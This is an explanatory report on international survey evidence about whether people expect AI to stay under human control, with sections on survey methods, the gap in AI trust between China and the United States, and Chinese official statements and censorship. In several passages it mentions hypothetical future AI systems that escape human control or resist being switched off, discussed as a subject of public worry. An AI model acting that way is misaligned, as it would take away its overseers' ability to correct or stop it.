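# Public belief that AI will stay under human control: survey evidence from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere

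## What surveys about human control of AI measure

Public belief in lasting human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the expectation that people will always be able to direct, correct and stop AI systems. Polling organisations have surveyed people about AI in dozens of countries, but few of their questions are about control, and hardly any are about whether it will last. Pollsters far more often ask whether AI makes people hopeful or nervous, or what it will do to jobs. Newspapers often present the results as proof that some nations trust AI and others fear it.

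The opposite expectation is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote that this risk, once a theme of science fiction, had become a more pressing concern, and that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. Public opinion about this risk is hard to summarize in a single percentage, because the figure depends on the question, who answers it and the language they answer in.

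### Control, and the word "always"

A system is under human control if people can tell it what to do, change its behaviour when they dislike the results, and switch it off. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a company might be able to shut down a system that it cannot reliably correct. Survey questions tend to cover only one ability. One item in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how human-like descriptions of AI affect opinion, measured how far participants agreed that once AI systems are advanced enough, humans "may no longer be able to turn them off".

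"Control" can also mean individuals' control over decisions in their own lives, rather than humanity's control over AI. Elon University in the United States asked experts whether, by 2035, AI would let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" in their lives. The experts split, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023). An expert could answer no because they expect banks and employers to use software to make decisions that people cannot challenge, and still believe that those institutions will fully control the software.

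The claim that AI will "always" stay under human control covers every future system, including those nobody has yet designed, in every company and country that builds one. A single exception would refute it. Small risks also add up over time. Suppose the chance of losing control were 1% each year, and the years were independent. The probability that humans would keep control for 50 years would be about 61%, and for 100 years about 37%. Someone could therefore be 99% confident about next year and still have good reason to doubt "always". Most survey questions set a date, typically ten years ahead, so they don't measure what respondents expect after that.

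### Five kinds of question

The survey question closest to this report's subject is whether people expect humans to keep control of AI. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked people in Germany and China how likely they thought various statements about AI in ten years' time were, including that it "can no longer be controlled by humans". Small words matter a good deal in such items. The off-switch statement is that humans "may" lose the ability, so a person who sees a one-in-ten chance of this can agree with it and also agree that humans will probably keep control.

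How much people worry about an outcome depends on how likely it seems, how bad it would be and how often it comes to mind. Many people worry about plane crashes without expecting one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI, but this figure doesn't measure how many expect the threat to come true. GZERO Media (2026) described a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Loss of human control over advanced systems was among the most common fears, along with lost jobs and misuse by bad actors, but this ranking also doesn't measure how many people expect humans to lose control.

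Demand questions are about what somebody should do. For example, about 8 in 10 Americans told the AP-NORC poll that it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. People with almost any forecast could give this answer. One person may want the government to act because they think control is slipping, while another may be confident about the future because they assume the government will act. People who want AI controlled aren't necessarily hostile to it, either. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the full questionnaire from a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. About 41% supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it, but 84% of those who saw the statement that AI "requires careful management" agreed with it, so many supporters must have agreed.

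AI optimism, the view that AI brings more benefits than harms, is the most common subject of international polls about AI, often alongside trust in companies or governments to handle the technology. Even polls on this subject can give different impressions depending on the question. On 17 September 2026, Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, presented pessimistic results from a 37-country survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Five days later, Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, presented optimistic results from a survey by the polling company Gallup, also covering 37 countries. In 34 of the countries Gallup surveyed, more adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The two results are compatible,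 since a person may like AI and still expect it to destroy jobs. Neither shows what people think about human control of AI, because someone may be optimistic while accepting some risk of losing control for the sake of better medicine, or pessimistic only because they fear unemployment caused by machines that stay fully under control.

Some questions measure beliefs that are related to human control of AI but distinct from it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of preferences about regulation, includes a seven-point scale on how predictable the consequences of AI are for society. A respondent could find those consequences hard to predict and still believe that people can control AI.

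Finally, some surveys ask people to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Extinction and loss of control overlap, but humans could survive under systems they cannot stop, and could also die out because someone used an obedient system to build a weapon. The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. According to its *FAQ*, the group assigned three versions of the question at random, and each produced a median answer of 5% or 10%. The wording combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, so a respondent who feared only disempowerment would also have given a higher probability.

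The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such framing itself promotes the idea of an existential threat. Using three versions of the question partly guards against the effects of any one wording, but it doesn't address his objection, because all three share the premise. The objection matters more for the overall level of the answers than for differences between groups who read the same wording.

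### One public, four headlines

Different survey questions can produce very different answers even when people's beliefs are the same. In an invented example, 100 people each state the chance that humans will ever lose control of AI. Twenty say zero, 40 say 10%, 25 say 30% and 15 say 60%.

| Question about the invented 100 | Number | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Who is certain that control will last? | 20 | Only one in five sure AI will stay under control |
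| Who thinks it more likely than not that control will last? | 85 | Vast majority expect humans to stay in charge |
| Who has some ground for concern? | 80 | Four in five see risk of losing control of AI |
| Who expects humans to lose control? | 15 | Few believe AI will escape human control |

All four headlines are accurate, and so would be a headline giving the mean estimate, 20.5%, or the median, 10%. The example also shows a problem with the statement "AI will always remain controllable". If people read it strictly, only the 20 who say zero should agree. In practice people round, and many of the 65 who think lasting control is likely but not certain would also tick "agree". The number who agree could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 85 without any difference in what people believe.

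Real answers are spread out in a similar way. In the 2018 American survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 573 people for the chance that AI would cause widespread harm within ten years. About 11% put it below 5%, 79% put it at 5% or more, including 28% who put it above 60%, and the rest did not know. The definition of harm included deliberate misuse, so these are not estimates of loss of control. Polls that offer verbal categories don't show this spread. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, but people can see a moderate risk of something and still expect it not to happen.

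Selective reporting can mislead even when the question is clear. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the opposite. Reporting only those figures would show twice as many pessimists as optimists but leave out the largest group, the 43% who thought the risks and benefits were about equal.

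### Who answers

For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population. Pew Research Center recruits its American panel by sampling home addresses, which gives nearly all US adults a chance of selection, and interviews some members by telephone. Random selection lets pollsters calculate sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people, a share p has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3.1 percentage points for an even split among 1,000 people. Errors in real surveys are somewhat larger because many of the people drawn refuse to answer and pollsters have to weight the rest.

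A quota panel is drawn from volunteers who have signed up to take surveys online. The survey company picks among them until the group matches the population on traits such as age and sex. This is cheap and fast, but the margin-of-error formula doesn't strictly apply, because nobody knows how volunteers differ from everyone else, and a larger panel doesn't fix that.

The news outlet California Insider asked its readers for a prediction more directly than most surveys do, and 69% disagreed that humans will be able to maintain control over increasingly advanced AI systems. The poll used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach, so the figure describes only the readers who chose to respond to a poll about AI and can't be generalized to Californians or Americans.

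Good samples are scarce in this field. Of the 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples and 39% used quotas or weights. The remaining 43% recruited people online without probability sampling, quotas or weights.

The problem is worse for international comparisons, because online panels reach different parts of the population in different countries. Joining a panel takes an internet connection, a device, some ease with reading forms and a reason to bother. Most adults in the United States or Germany meet the first three conditions. Many fewer do in poorer countries and in rural China, so panels in these countries lean towards city dwellers with more schooling. Quotas for age and sex do little to correct this, because a retired teacher in Chengdu can fill a place for women over 60 while farmers of the same age are left out. A comparison of China with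 the United States may therefore compare urban, educated Chinese people with something closer to the whole American public.

Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it but can also be more concerned about particular risks. A survey panel that is more educated than the country's population may therefore overstate the country's general optimism about AI. It may also misstate belief that AI will stay under human control, but the direction of that error is harder to guess.

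The definition of "educated" can also vary by country within a survey. In its 25-country survey, Pew Research Center (2025) counted people who had finished upper secondary school as more educated in middle-income countries and as less educated in high-income ones. This makes sense for comparing education levels within a country, but "less educated" groups in two countries may have had quite different schooling.

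### Words and scales

Translation can also introduce differences in meaning. The French *contrôler* often means to check or inspect, which is weaker than to command. The Chinese *kekong*, "controllable", appears regularly in official phrases about secure technology and may have a positive connotation that the English word lacks. Pollsters can look for mistakes by having a second translator put the questionnaire back into the original language and comparing the two versions, but this is less effective at detecting differences in tone.

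People also differ in how they use a scale. Some agree with almost any statement, a habit called acquiescence that is more common in some countries than in others. Others avoid the extremes, a pattern researchers have repeatedly reported among East Asian respondents. If one person in ten agrees with everything, this can raise agreement by as much as ten percentage points for both "AI will always remain controllable" and "AI will one day escape human control". A poll that includes only one of these statements can therefore overstate confidence or fear, depending on which it uses. Pollsters can detect the problem by putting each version to a random half of the sample, but few polls on AI do so. Respondents may also be afraid to answer honestly, a particular concern in China, and better wording may not solve that.

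The answer options affect the results too. In Ipsos' *Widespread concern about artificial intelligence*, a poll of 20,107 adults in 27 countries, 41% agreed that they were worried about the use of AI, 27% disagreed and 32% chose the middle option. Other questionnaires offer only degrees of agreement or disagreement and "don't know". Without a middle option, those 32% would have to choose one of these answers, and they might not split the same way in every country.

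### What pollsters have asked across countries

Surveys cover optimism about AI and trust in it far better than other attitudes. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on several large surveys to track opinion in more than 30 countries, mostly on general sentiment, jobs, trust and regulation. The Ipsos and Public First polls cover worry, although Public First's left out China.

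Demand questions have been asked in identical or nearly identical words in different countries, though this happens too rarely. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* adapted a statement from a 2017 European Union survey to compare American and European opinion. In early 2023 the Centre put the "careful management" statement to 13,350 people in ten European countries and the United States and found overwhelming agreement. The same year the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, had pollsters ask people in nine countries about independent safety tests for powerful AI. The nine included Japan, Singapore and South Korea, but not China.

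Estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction come mostly from AI researchers and from polls in single countries. The largest gap in the survey evidence is on whether people expect AI to stay under human control. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which 10.4% compared countries and 8.4% covered China. Almost none covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, which is the subject of most discussion about losing control. No published survey appears to have put the statement "AI will always remain controllable" in the same words to Chinese, American and European samples.

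The study by Brauner and colleagues comes closest to measuring whether people expect AI to stay under human control, though only in China and Germany. Participants rated statements about AI in ten years' time on a scale from −100 (very unlikely) to +100 (very likely). The statement that humans can no longer control AI averaged −37.0 among Chinese participants and 0.0 among Germans. Chinese participants rated "destroys humanity" as more likely than Germans did, with averages of −19.0 and −54.2. A national habit of choosing low numbers could not produce this reversal, because it would lower both of a country's averages.

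The difference between the Chinese and German scores could be due to chance. The researchers recruited 60 Chinese and 52 German participants through personal contacts, and each person rated only 15 of 71 statements, so on average about a dozen people per country, at most, rated any one statement. Women made up most of the Chinese group but a minority of the German one. Because the scores are averages, a German mean of zero could mean that participants were undecided or that they were split between opposite ends of the scale. Both groups gave an average score of 5.6 to a further statement containing the word "always", that in ten years AI is always subordinate to humans in working life.

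## The view that some nations trust AI and others fear it

Brauner and colleagues compared about a hundred people in two countries, but surveys of tens of thousands also divide countries into confident and anxious groups. China is near the top of the confident group, which also includes much of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The anxious group consists of the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and several countries in continental Europe. The surveys support this division fairly well, but they give much weaker support to the further claim that Chinese people believe AI will stay under human control and Americans do not.

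### The evidence for a divide

The polling company Ipsos has the longest series of results. Since 2022 its annual AI Monitor has asked online panels in about 30 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In the first edition, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans agreed. By 2024 the figures had risen slightly to 83% and 39%, leaving the gap almost unchanged. Optimism also rose in many other countries between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and South-East Asians were the most optimistic.

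Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that whether someone is positive or sceptical about AI "depends on where you live". People in Asia and Latin America were again more likely than average to see more benefits than drawbacks and to feel excited. Britain is typical of the anxious countries. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said that AI products and services made them nervous, against an average of 50% across 32 countries, and only 29% were excited.

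Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the largest academic survey, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, between November 2024 and January 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

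The most quoted figures come from the public relations firm Edelman. It surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries from 17 to 27 October 2025 for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). In China 87% said they trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reported that 54% of Chinese respondents and 17% of Americans in the same survey embraced greater use of AI. Chinese respondents were also more likely to think AI could help with climate change, mental health and poverty.

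Pew Research Center found a similar pattern by other methods, so online panels alone could not explain it. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported on nationally representative surveys in 25 countries, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, and Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) noted that only Italy matched them. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India. Pew's next survey covered 37 countries, and Lippert reported that concern was especially widespread in the high-income ones.

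In a 2026 poll, Public First asked people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* ranked the countries by the balance of answers. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | What it measured | Confident end | Anxious end |
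|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 2024 | Online panels, 32 countries | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | China 83% | US 39% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | Over 48,000 people, 47 countries | Benefits of AI outweigh its risks | China 69% | US 35% |
| Poushter and colleagues | 2025 | Nationally representative samples, 25 countries | More concerned than excited | South Korea 16% | US and Italy 50% |
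| Edelman | Oct 2025 | About 1,000 online in each of 5 countries | Trust in AI | China 87% | US 32% |
| Public First | 2026 | Over 18,000 people, 15 countries | AI makes society better or worse | Nigeria | US and Canada |

These organizations asked different questions and recruited respondents in different ways, so a single badly worded question cannot explain the divide. Chance cannot explain it either, because Edelman's gap between China and the United States is 55 percentage points. If its panels were simple random samples of 1,000 people each, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 3.6 points.

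Panel bias is a more serious worry, since panels in China overrepresent educated city dwellers, but it would have to be enormous to remove a gap of this size. If only half of Chinese adults resembled Edelman's panel, and just 40% of the other half trusted AI, about 64% of the country would still trust it, twice the American share.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. In Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), which used the firm's main annual survey, 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, 15 points fewer than in the October poll. The American figure was 32% both times. Chinese trust may have jumped within a year, or the two surveys may have differed in whom they reached and what else they asked about. Edelman also usually sets a fairly low threshold for "trust". Respondents rate their trust on a nine-point scale, and the firm counts any score of six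 or more, so someone just above the midpoint counts the same as someone who answers nine.

### Countries that fit badly

Brazil is in the confident group in the Edelman and Public First polls. In Pew's poll, however, about half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, close to the American share. Brazilians may well think AI will benefit society overall and still feel more worried than excited about it. Ipsos' researchers noticed the same mixture worldwide in 2026, when nearly as many people said AI made them excited as said it made them nervous, and many said both.

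South Korea is rich and had the lowest concern in Pew's survey, which doesn't fit a divide between rich and poor countries. Its low concern doesn't clearly show enthusiasm either, because Pew's question had a middle option, and people who avoid the "concerned" answer often choose "equally concerned and excited" instead. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and only 16% were more excited. No more than three in ten people said they were mainly excited in any of the 25 countries. Japan is also hard to class as trusting or fearful, since Japanese respondents in Ipsos' polls have been among the least nervous in the world without being especially excited.

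Placing countries along a range from anxious to confident is more accurate than dividing them into two blocs. English-speaking countries fall towards the anxious end on nearly every question, China and much of South-East Asia fall towards the confident end, and the positions of many others change with the wording of the question. The large difference between China and the United States still needs explaining.

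### Growth and daily benefits

One explanation is economic growth. Income per person in China has risen more than tenfold since 1990, after inflation. People who saw new technology arrive with better housing, faster trains and higher wages have some reason to expect the next technology to help them too. Americans have also grown richer, but more slowly, and many associate recent technology with closed factories or social media they would rather their children didn't use.

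GZERO Media's account of the Public First poll links optimism in developing countries to the expectation that AI will drive growth and widen access to opportunities. A chatbot that gives passable medical advice is more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor than to someone with a clinic nearby.

Past economic growth explains trust in AI well in China, India and Vietnam but poorly in Brazil, where income per person hardly rose in the decade after 2013 and trust in AI was still twice the American level in Edelman's poll. Expected growth can explain Brazil, but expecting AI to bring growth is itself a kind of optimism about AI, so this explanation is close to circular. To test it, a researcher would need to measure people's expectations for the economy separately from their expectations for AI and check whether the first predict the second.

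Another explanation is that people trust what visibly helps them every day. Semafor attributed Chinese enthusiasm for AI to how deeply it has become part of life there, starting in childhood. Edelman's results fit this explanation. Brazil and China had the most trust in AI and also the most use at work, with 61% of employees in Brazil and 60% in China using it at least weekly in their jobs, compared with 38% in Germany and 37% in both Britain and the United States.

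Five countries are too few to establish the cause, though. Brazil and China differ from Germany, Britain and the United States in average income, population age and many other ways, and any of these differences would correlate with trust as closely as weekly use does.

Comparisons among workers have a similar weakness. Edelman found that 63% of people who manage others used AI regularly, compared with about a quarter of non-managers. Enthusiasm for greater use ranged from 55% in the technology industry to 20% in transport. Using AI may make people like it, but people who already like it also choose to use it more and to work in industries that sell it. Managers also have reason to be relaxed because they often decide whose tasks the software takes over.

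Gallup's 37-country survey is harder to reconcile with the explanation that daily benefits from AI make people confident about the future. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reported that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

A weaker version of the explanation could still hold, in which the benefit people notice matters, rather than how often they use AI. An office worker in Ohio might use a chatbot every day because the boss insists on it, and resent it, while a shopkeeper in Chengdu might use one twice a week and credit it with doubling sales. To tell these cases apart, international surveys would need questions about specific gains, such as money earned or hours saved.

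Training may matter as well. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, people in advanced economies reported less training in AI and less knowledge of it than people in emerging economies. These are self-reports, and respondents who think well of AI may also rate their own knowledge of it more highly.

### Institutions and office jobs

Some people who hold this view attribute the difference to trust in institutions. Most people cannot inspect an AI system, so their opinion of it depends partly on whether they expect companies to behave well and governments to step in. Stanford HAI found that South-East Asians, the most optimistic about AI in Ipsos' data, were also the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it. Pew found that about 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate the use of AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans,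 and that India also had one of the lowest levels of concern about AI.

Of the factors used to explain the national differences, trust in regulators is the closest to belief in human control. Someone who expects the government to act in time has more reason to expect AI to stay controllable than someone who thinks politicians are incompetent or corrupt. But Pew asked about regulating the use of AI, which most people probably take to mean privacy, fraud and fake videos. A government could handle all of those well and still be unable to stop a system much more capable than its own experts. General loyalty to the government may also raise reported trust, and in China state influence over public debate may raise it further.

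People in rich countries have another reason to worry about AI, which is that many of them work in offices. Language models can do many of the tasks of clerks, programmers, translators and junior lawyers, but they can't yet do manual work such as harvesting rice or repairing a roof. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. GZERO Media noted that concern about white-collar and entry-level jobs was especially strong in the advanced economies that Public First polled.

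Pew's 2026 survey found a similar pattern. People in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). In the United States, 71% expected fewer jobs, the third-highest share of any country surveyed (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026).

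Edelman also found that people on lower incomes felt economically vulnerable because of AI, and so did close to half of high earners in the United States. Richard Edelman (2025), the firm's chief executive, wrote of deep unease about jobs and said ordinary consumers do not understand how they would benefit from AI. To reduce distrust, the firm recommends better communication and good experiences at work. It sells communication advice to companies, so it has an interest in attributing distrust to poor messaging, though the survey figures don't depend on that explanation.

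Fear for office jobs is probably the best supported of these explanations, because pollsters have asked about it directly and the answers differ between rich and poorer countries in the direction it predicts. It also has the least to do with control, since people can fear for their jobs and still expect AI to stay obedient. If job fears account for much of American pessimism, that part of the gap with China is not evidence of whether Americans expect humans to lose control of AI.

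### From optimism to belief in lasting control

None of the headline figures comes from a question about control. Ipsos asked about products and services, which probably made respondents think of shopping recommendations, translation apps and chatbots. A Chinese respondent could answer that question, or Edelman's question about trust, with today's software in mind and have no opinion on future systems that might resist being switched off.

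It is still reasonable to infer something about belief in control from these answers. A person convinced that AI will escape human control would seldom say that its benefits outweigh its risks, and for some respondents "trust" may include the expectation that AI will do as people tell it. So optimism and belief in lasting control probably go together to some extent, and a more optimistic country would tend to have more people who expect AI to stay under human control.

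The more closely trust in AI is linked to belief in lasting human control, the more a gap in trust between two countries would carry over to that belief. Suppose a share *T* of a country's people trust AI. Among those who trust it, a share *a* expect humans to keep control for good, and among everyone else a share *b* do. The share of the whole population that expects lasting control is then *aT* + *b*(1 − *T*). If *a* and *b* are the same in both countries, the gap in belief is (*a* − *b*) times the gap in trust.

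If, to use invented figures, 60% of people who trust AI and 40% of everyone else expected humans to keep control of it, then 57% of Chinese people and 46% of Americans would expect this. That gap is 11 points, compared with the 55-point gap in trust that Edelman found between the two countries. It would be the full 55 points only if everyone who trusts AI expected lasting control and nobody else did.

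The two countries could also differ in a and b. Perhaps many Chinese people trust AI because it is useful and haven't thought about control, while Americans who trust it after years of public argument about its dangers tend to have concluded that humans will stay in charge. If a and b were 50% and 30% in China but 70% and 50% in the United States, then 47% of Chinese people and 56% of Americans would expect lasting control. The more trusting country would then be less confident about control. These numbers are also made up, and nothing in the surveys suggests that this is true, but the headline figures alone can't rule it out.

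Some evidence suggests that people separate the usefulness of AI from its long-run effects. Gault described Americans as loving to use AI while fearing that it will make the world worse. In many countries, the share who told Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. But Public First asked each year from 2024 to 2026 whether AI would make things better or worse for respondents themselves, for society and for the next generation, and *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) reported that the answers had become more pessimistic. The comparison is rough because the countries and years only partly overlap, but both trends would appear if people were coming to like the products more while worrying more about the next generation. Expectations about lasting human control concern the long term far more than current products, so Ipsos' long series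 is a poor guide to them.

The evidence on Chinese opinion is thinner than the number of surveys suggests. Neither Pew nor Public First polled people in China. Pew's 25 countries included only Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea from Asia and the Pacific. Pew did ask people elsewhere whether they trusted China to regulate AI, and a median of 27% did. Public First's respondents, also outside China, tended to see the United States as falling behind it. The case that Chinese people are unusually confident therefore rests on Ipsos, Edelman and the Melbourne survey, all of which used online panels.

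Public First's survey came closest to the subject of control. AI in general troubled many respondents, and just over a third ranked its development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between states. According to GZERO Media, many described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. Some may have imagined machines that resist being switched off, and others may have imagined people gradually handing over so many decisions that they forget how to make them. The published account gives no percentage for these answers and does not divide them by country, so it can't show whether fear of AI taking control is more common in Canada than in Nigeria, where people were far more hopeful about what AI would do for society.

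## The view that Chinese confidence reflects state control of debate

The surveys in which Chinese respondents express high confidence in AI all took place in a country where the government decides which opinions may circulate. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that the lack of visible opposition to AI in China is poor evidence of consent, because it comes partly from political control. She doesn't dispute that many Chinese people find AI useful.

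### From control to quiet

Wang begins by arguing that the Chinese state decides what AI is for. In 2017 the government set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Once the leadership treats a technology as strategic, local governments, banks, companies and research institutes all work towards the same goal. Company founders leave the large questions to the state because they have seen what happens to people who don't. Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for five years after criticising financial regulators. American executives, by contrast, talk constantly about how AI will transform civilization.

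According to Wang, the state has also censored articles that urged it to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. She describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. When Lao later warned that a planned national internet ID would extend state control over citizens' lives, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her.

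Wang attributes the absence of organized opposition to AI in China to a lack of groups that turn private worry into public pressure. Censorship alone would not explain it, since people can be unhappy about something without reading about it. In the United States, digital rights organizations, labour groups, environmental activists and parents all campaign against particular uses of AI, and some of them sue. Since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, the Chinese government has crushed such independent organizations and imprisoned human rights lawyers. Wang adds that AI surveillance makes the problem worse by helping the state see when people find one another and organize.

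This is a convincing account of why China has no protest movement against AI. Its implications for surveys are less clear, because people don't need to organize to answer a questionnaire. Political control could raise the confidence that surveys record in two ways. People who mostly hear good news about AI may sincerely come to believe it, or people with doubts may give the answer they think is safe or expected, which is called preference falsification. Better guarantees of anonymity would reveal hidden doubts but would not change the answers of people who are sincerely confident. Wang presents no survey evidence for either process.

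### Which complaints circulate

Wang concedes that the state doesn't suppress all criticism. Complaints about lost jobs and scams appear, especially when their authors present them as part of responsible governance. When a Chinese court ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job, the case attracted wide discussion.

Other evidence suggests that this concession is broad. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, a spokesperson for the AI company DeepSeek warned that AI would replace most human jobs and severely disrupt society. Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* reports that the spokesperson also asked AI companies to tell the public which jobs would go first. *Workers' Daily*, a state-run newspaper, has called for a "dam" to protect labour rights, according to The Next Web's *China’s state-run Workers’ Daily calls for a ‘dam’ to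 protect labour rights*.

Public anger can even change official thinking. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan traced the government's growing concern about jobs partly to an outburst on social media over driverless taxis in Wuhan, as several influential people in Chinese AI policy had independently told him. The episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese people dare not express fears about AI at all, though Wang would probably reply that the state still chose which complaint to hear and what to do about it.

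Chinese journalists have been critical of AI too. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* describes a study of 23 of the most influential investigative reports on AI published on the messaging app WeChat between 2019 and 2023. Most were sceptical or hostile. The best known, by *People* magazine, showed delivery riders risking their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm, and two large companies promised changes after it spread. Investigative reports tend to be critical anywhere, so the sample can't show what ordinary coverage is like. Reporters also held back in some areas, seldom following regulation or major lawsuits closely before officials had made a decision. Their investigations were more likely to bring change when they matched regulators' own plans.

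Several of these reports described workers losing control of their time to software whose decisions nobody could challenge, but the companies running the software still controlled it. A reader could finish such an article angry about AI at work and as sure as before that humans can switch it off.

Wang's examples of censorship concern foreign technology, national isolation, creative work and state surveillance, which all touch on the government's own policies. None of them concerns AI escaping human control either. General censorship may still affect that subject. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against content that spreads pessimism. The targets included complaints about family life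 and mockery of bosses. A gloomy post about the end of humanity might well fall under such a campaign, particularly as the big platforms now use AI to find sensitive material. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained that human reviewers could no longer keep up with more than a billion people online.

### Official statements about losing control

China's leaders and state journals have repeatedly raised the possibility that AI could escape human control, and have become more direct about it in 2026. They would be unlikely to do this if the state wanted its citizens to think it could never happen.

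In September 2021 a Chinese government committee issued ethical norms for AI, published in full in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). They include an instruction to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (*shizhong chuyu renlei kongzhi zhi xia*). This phrase ends a list of individual rights to decide whether to accept an AI service, to stop interacting with it at any time and to halt the system's operation. Under the norms, people should also neither underestimate nor exaggerate the ethical risks. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, came with a note that the document names no means of enforcement and no punishments.

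China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, in the version published by the Ministry of Commerce, tells research and development organizations to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The opening of the text, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version, refers to "unpredictable risks". The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* of July 2024, published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, is milder. It lists controllability alongside safety, reliability and fairness as something to ensure while promoting AI.

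Chinese diplomats had meanwhile been warning about AI abroad. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies catastrophic AI risks, collects many of these warnings. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that humans must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. The Chinese scientist Yi Zeng told the Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI chose these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they aren't a representative sample of what Chinese officials say. Many also had foreign audiences, and few people in China may have noticed them.

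Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 reached a much larger public. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". State television devoted an episode of *Topics in Focus* to the speech, according to CGAIG's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), from a governance centre at Fudan University.

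In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had raised the danger for future technologies in general. But she doubted that the leadership shares the worries of AI safety researchers abroad. She also noted that *kekong*, the official word for "controllable", can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic products. The same ambiguity could affect a survey, because a respondent who agrees that AI is controllable may mean that the authorities can regulate it or that China doesn't depend on American suppliers.

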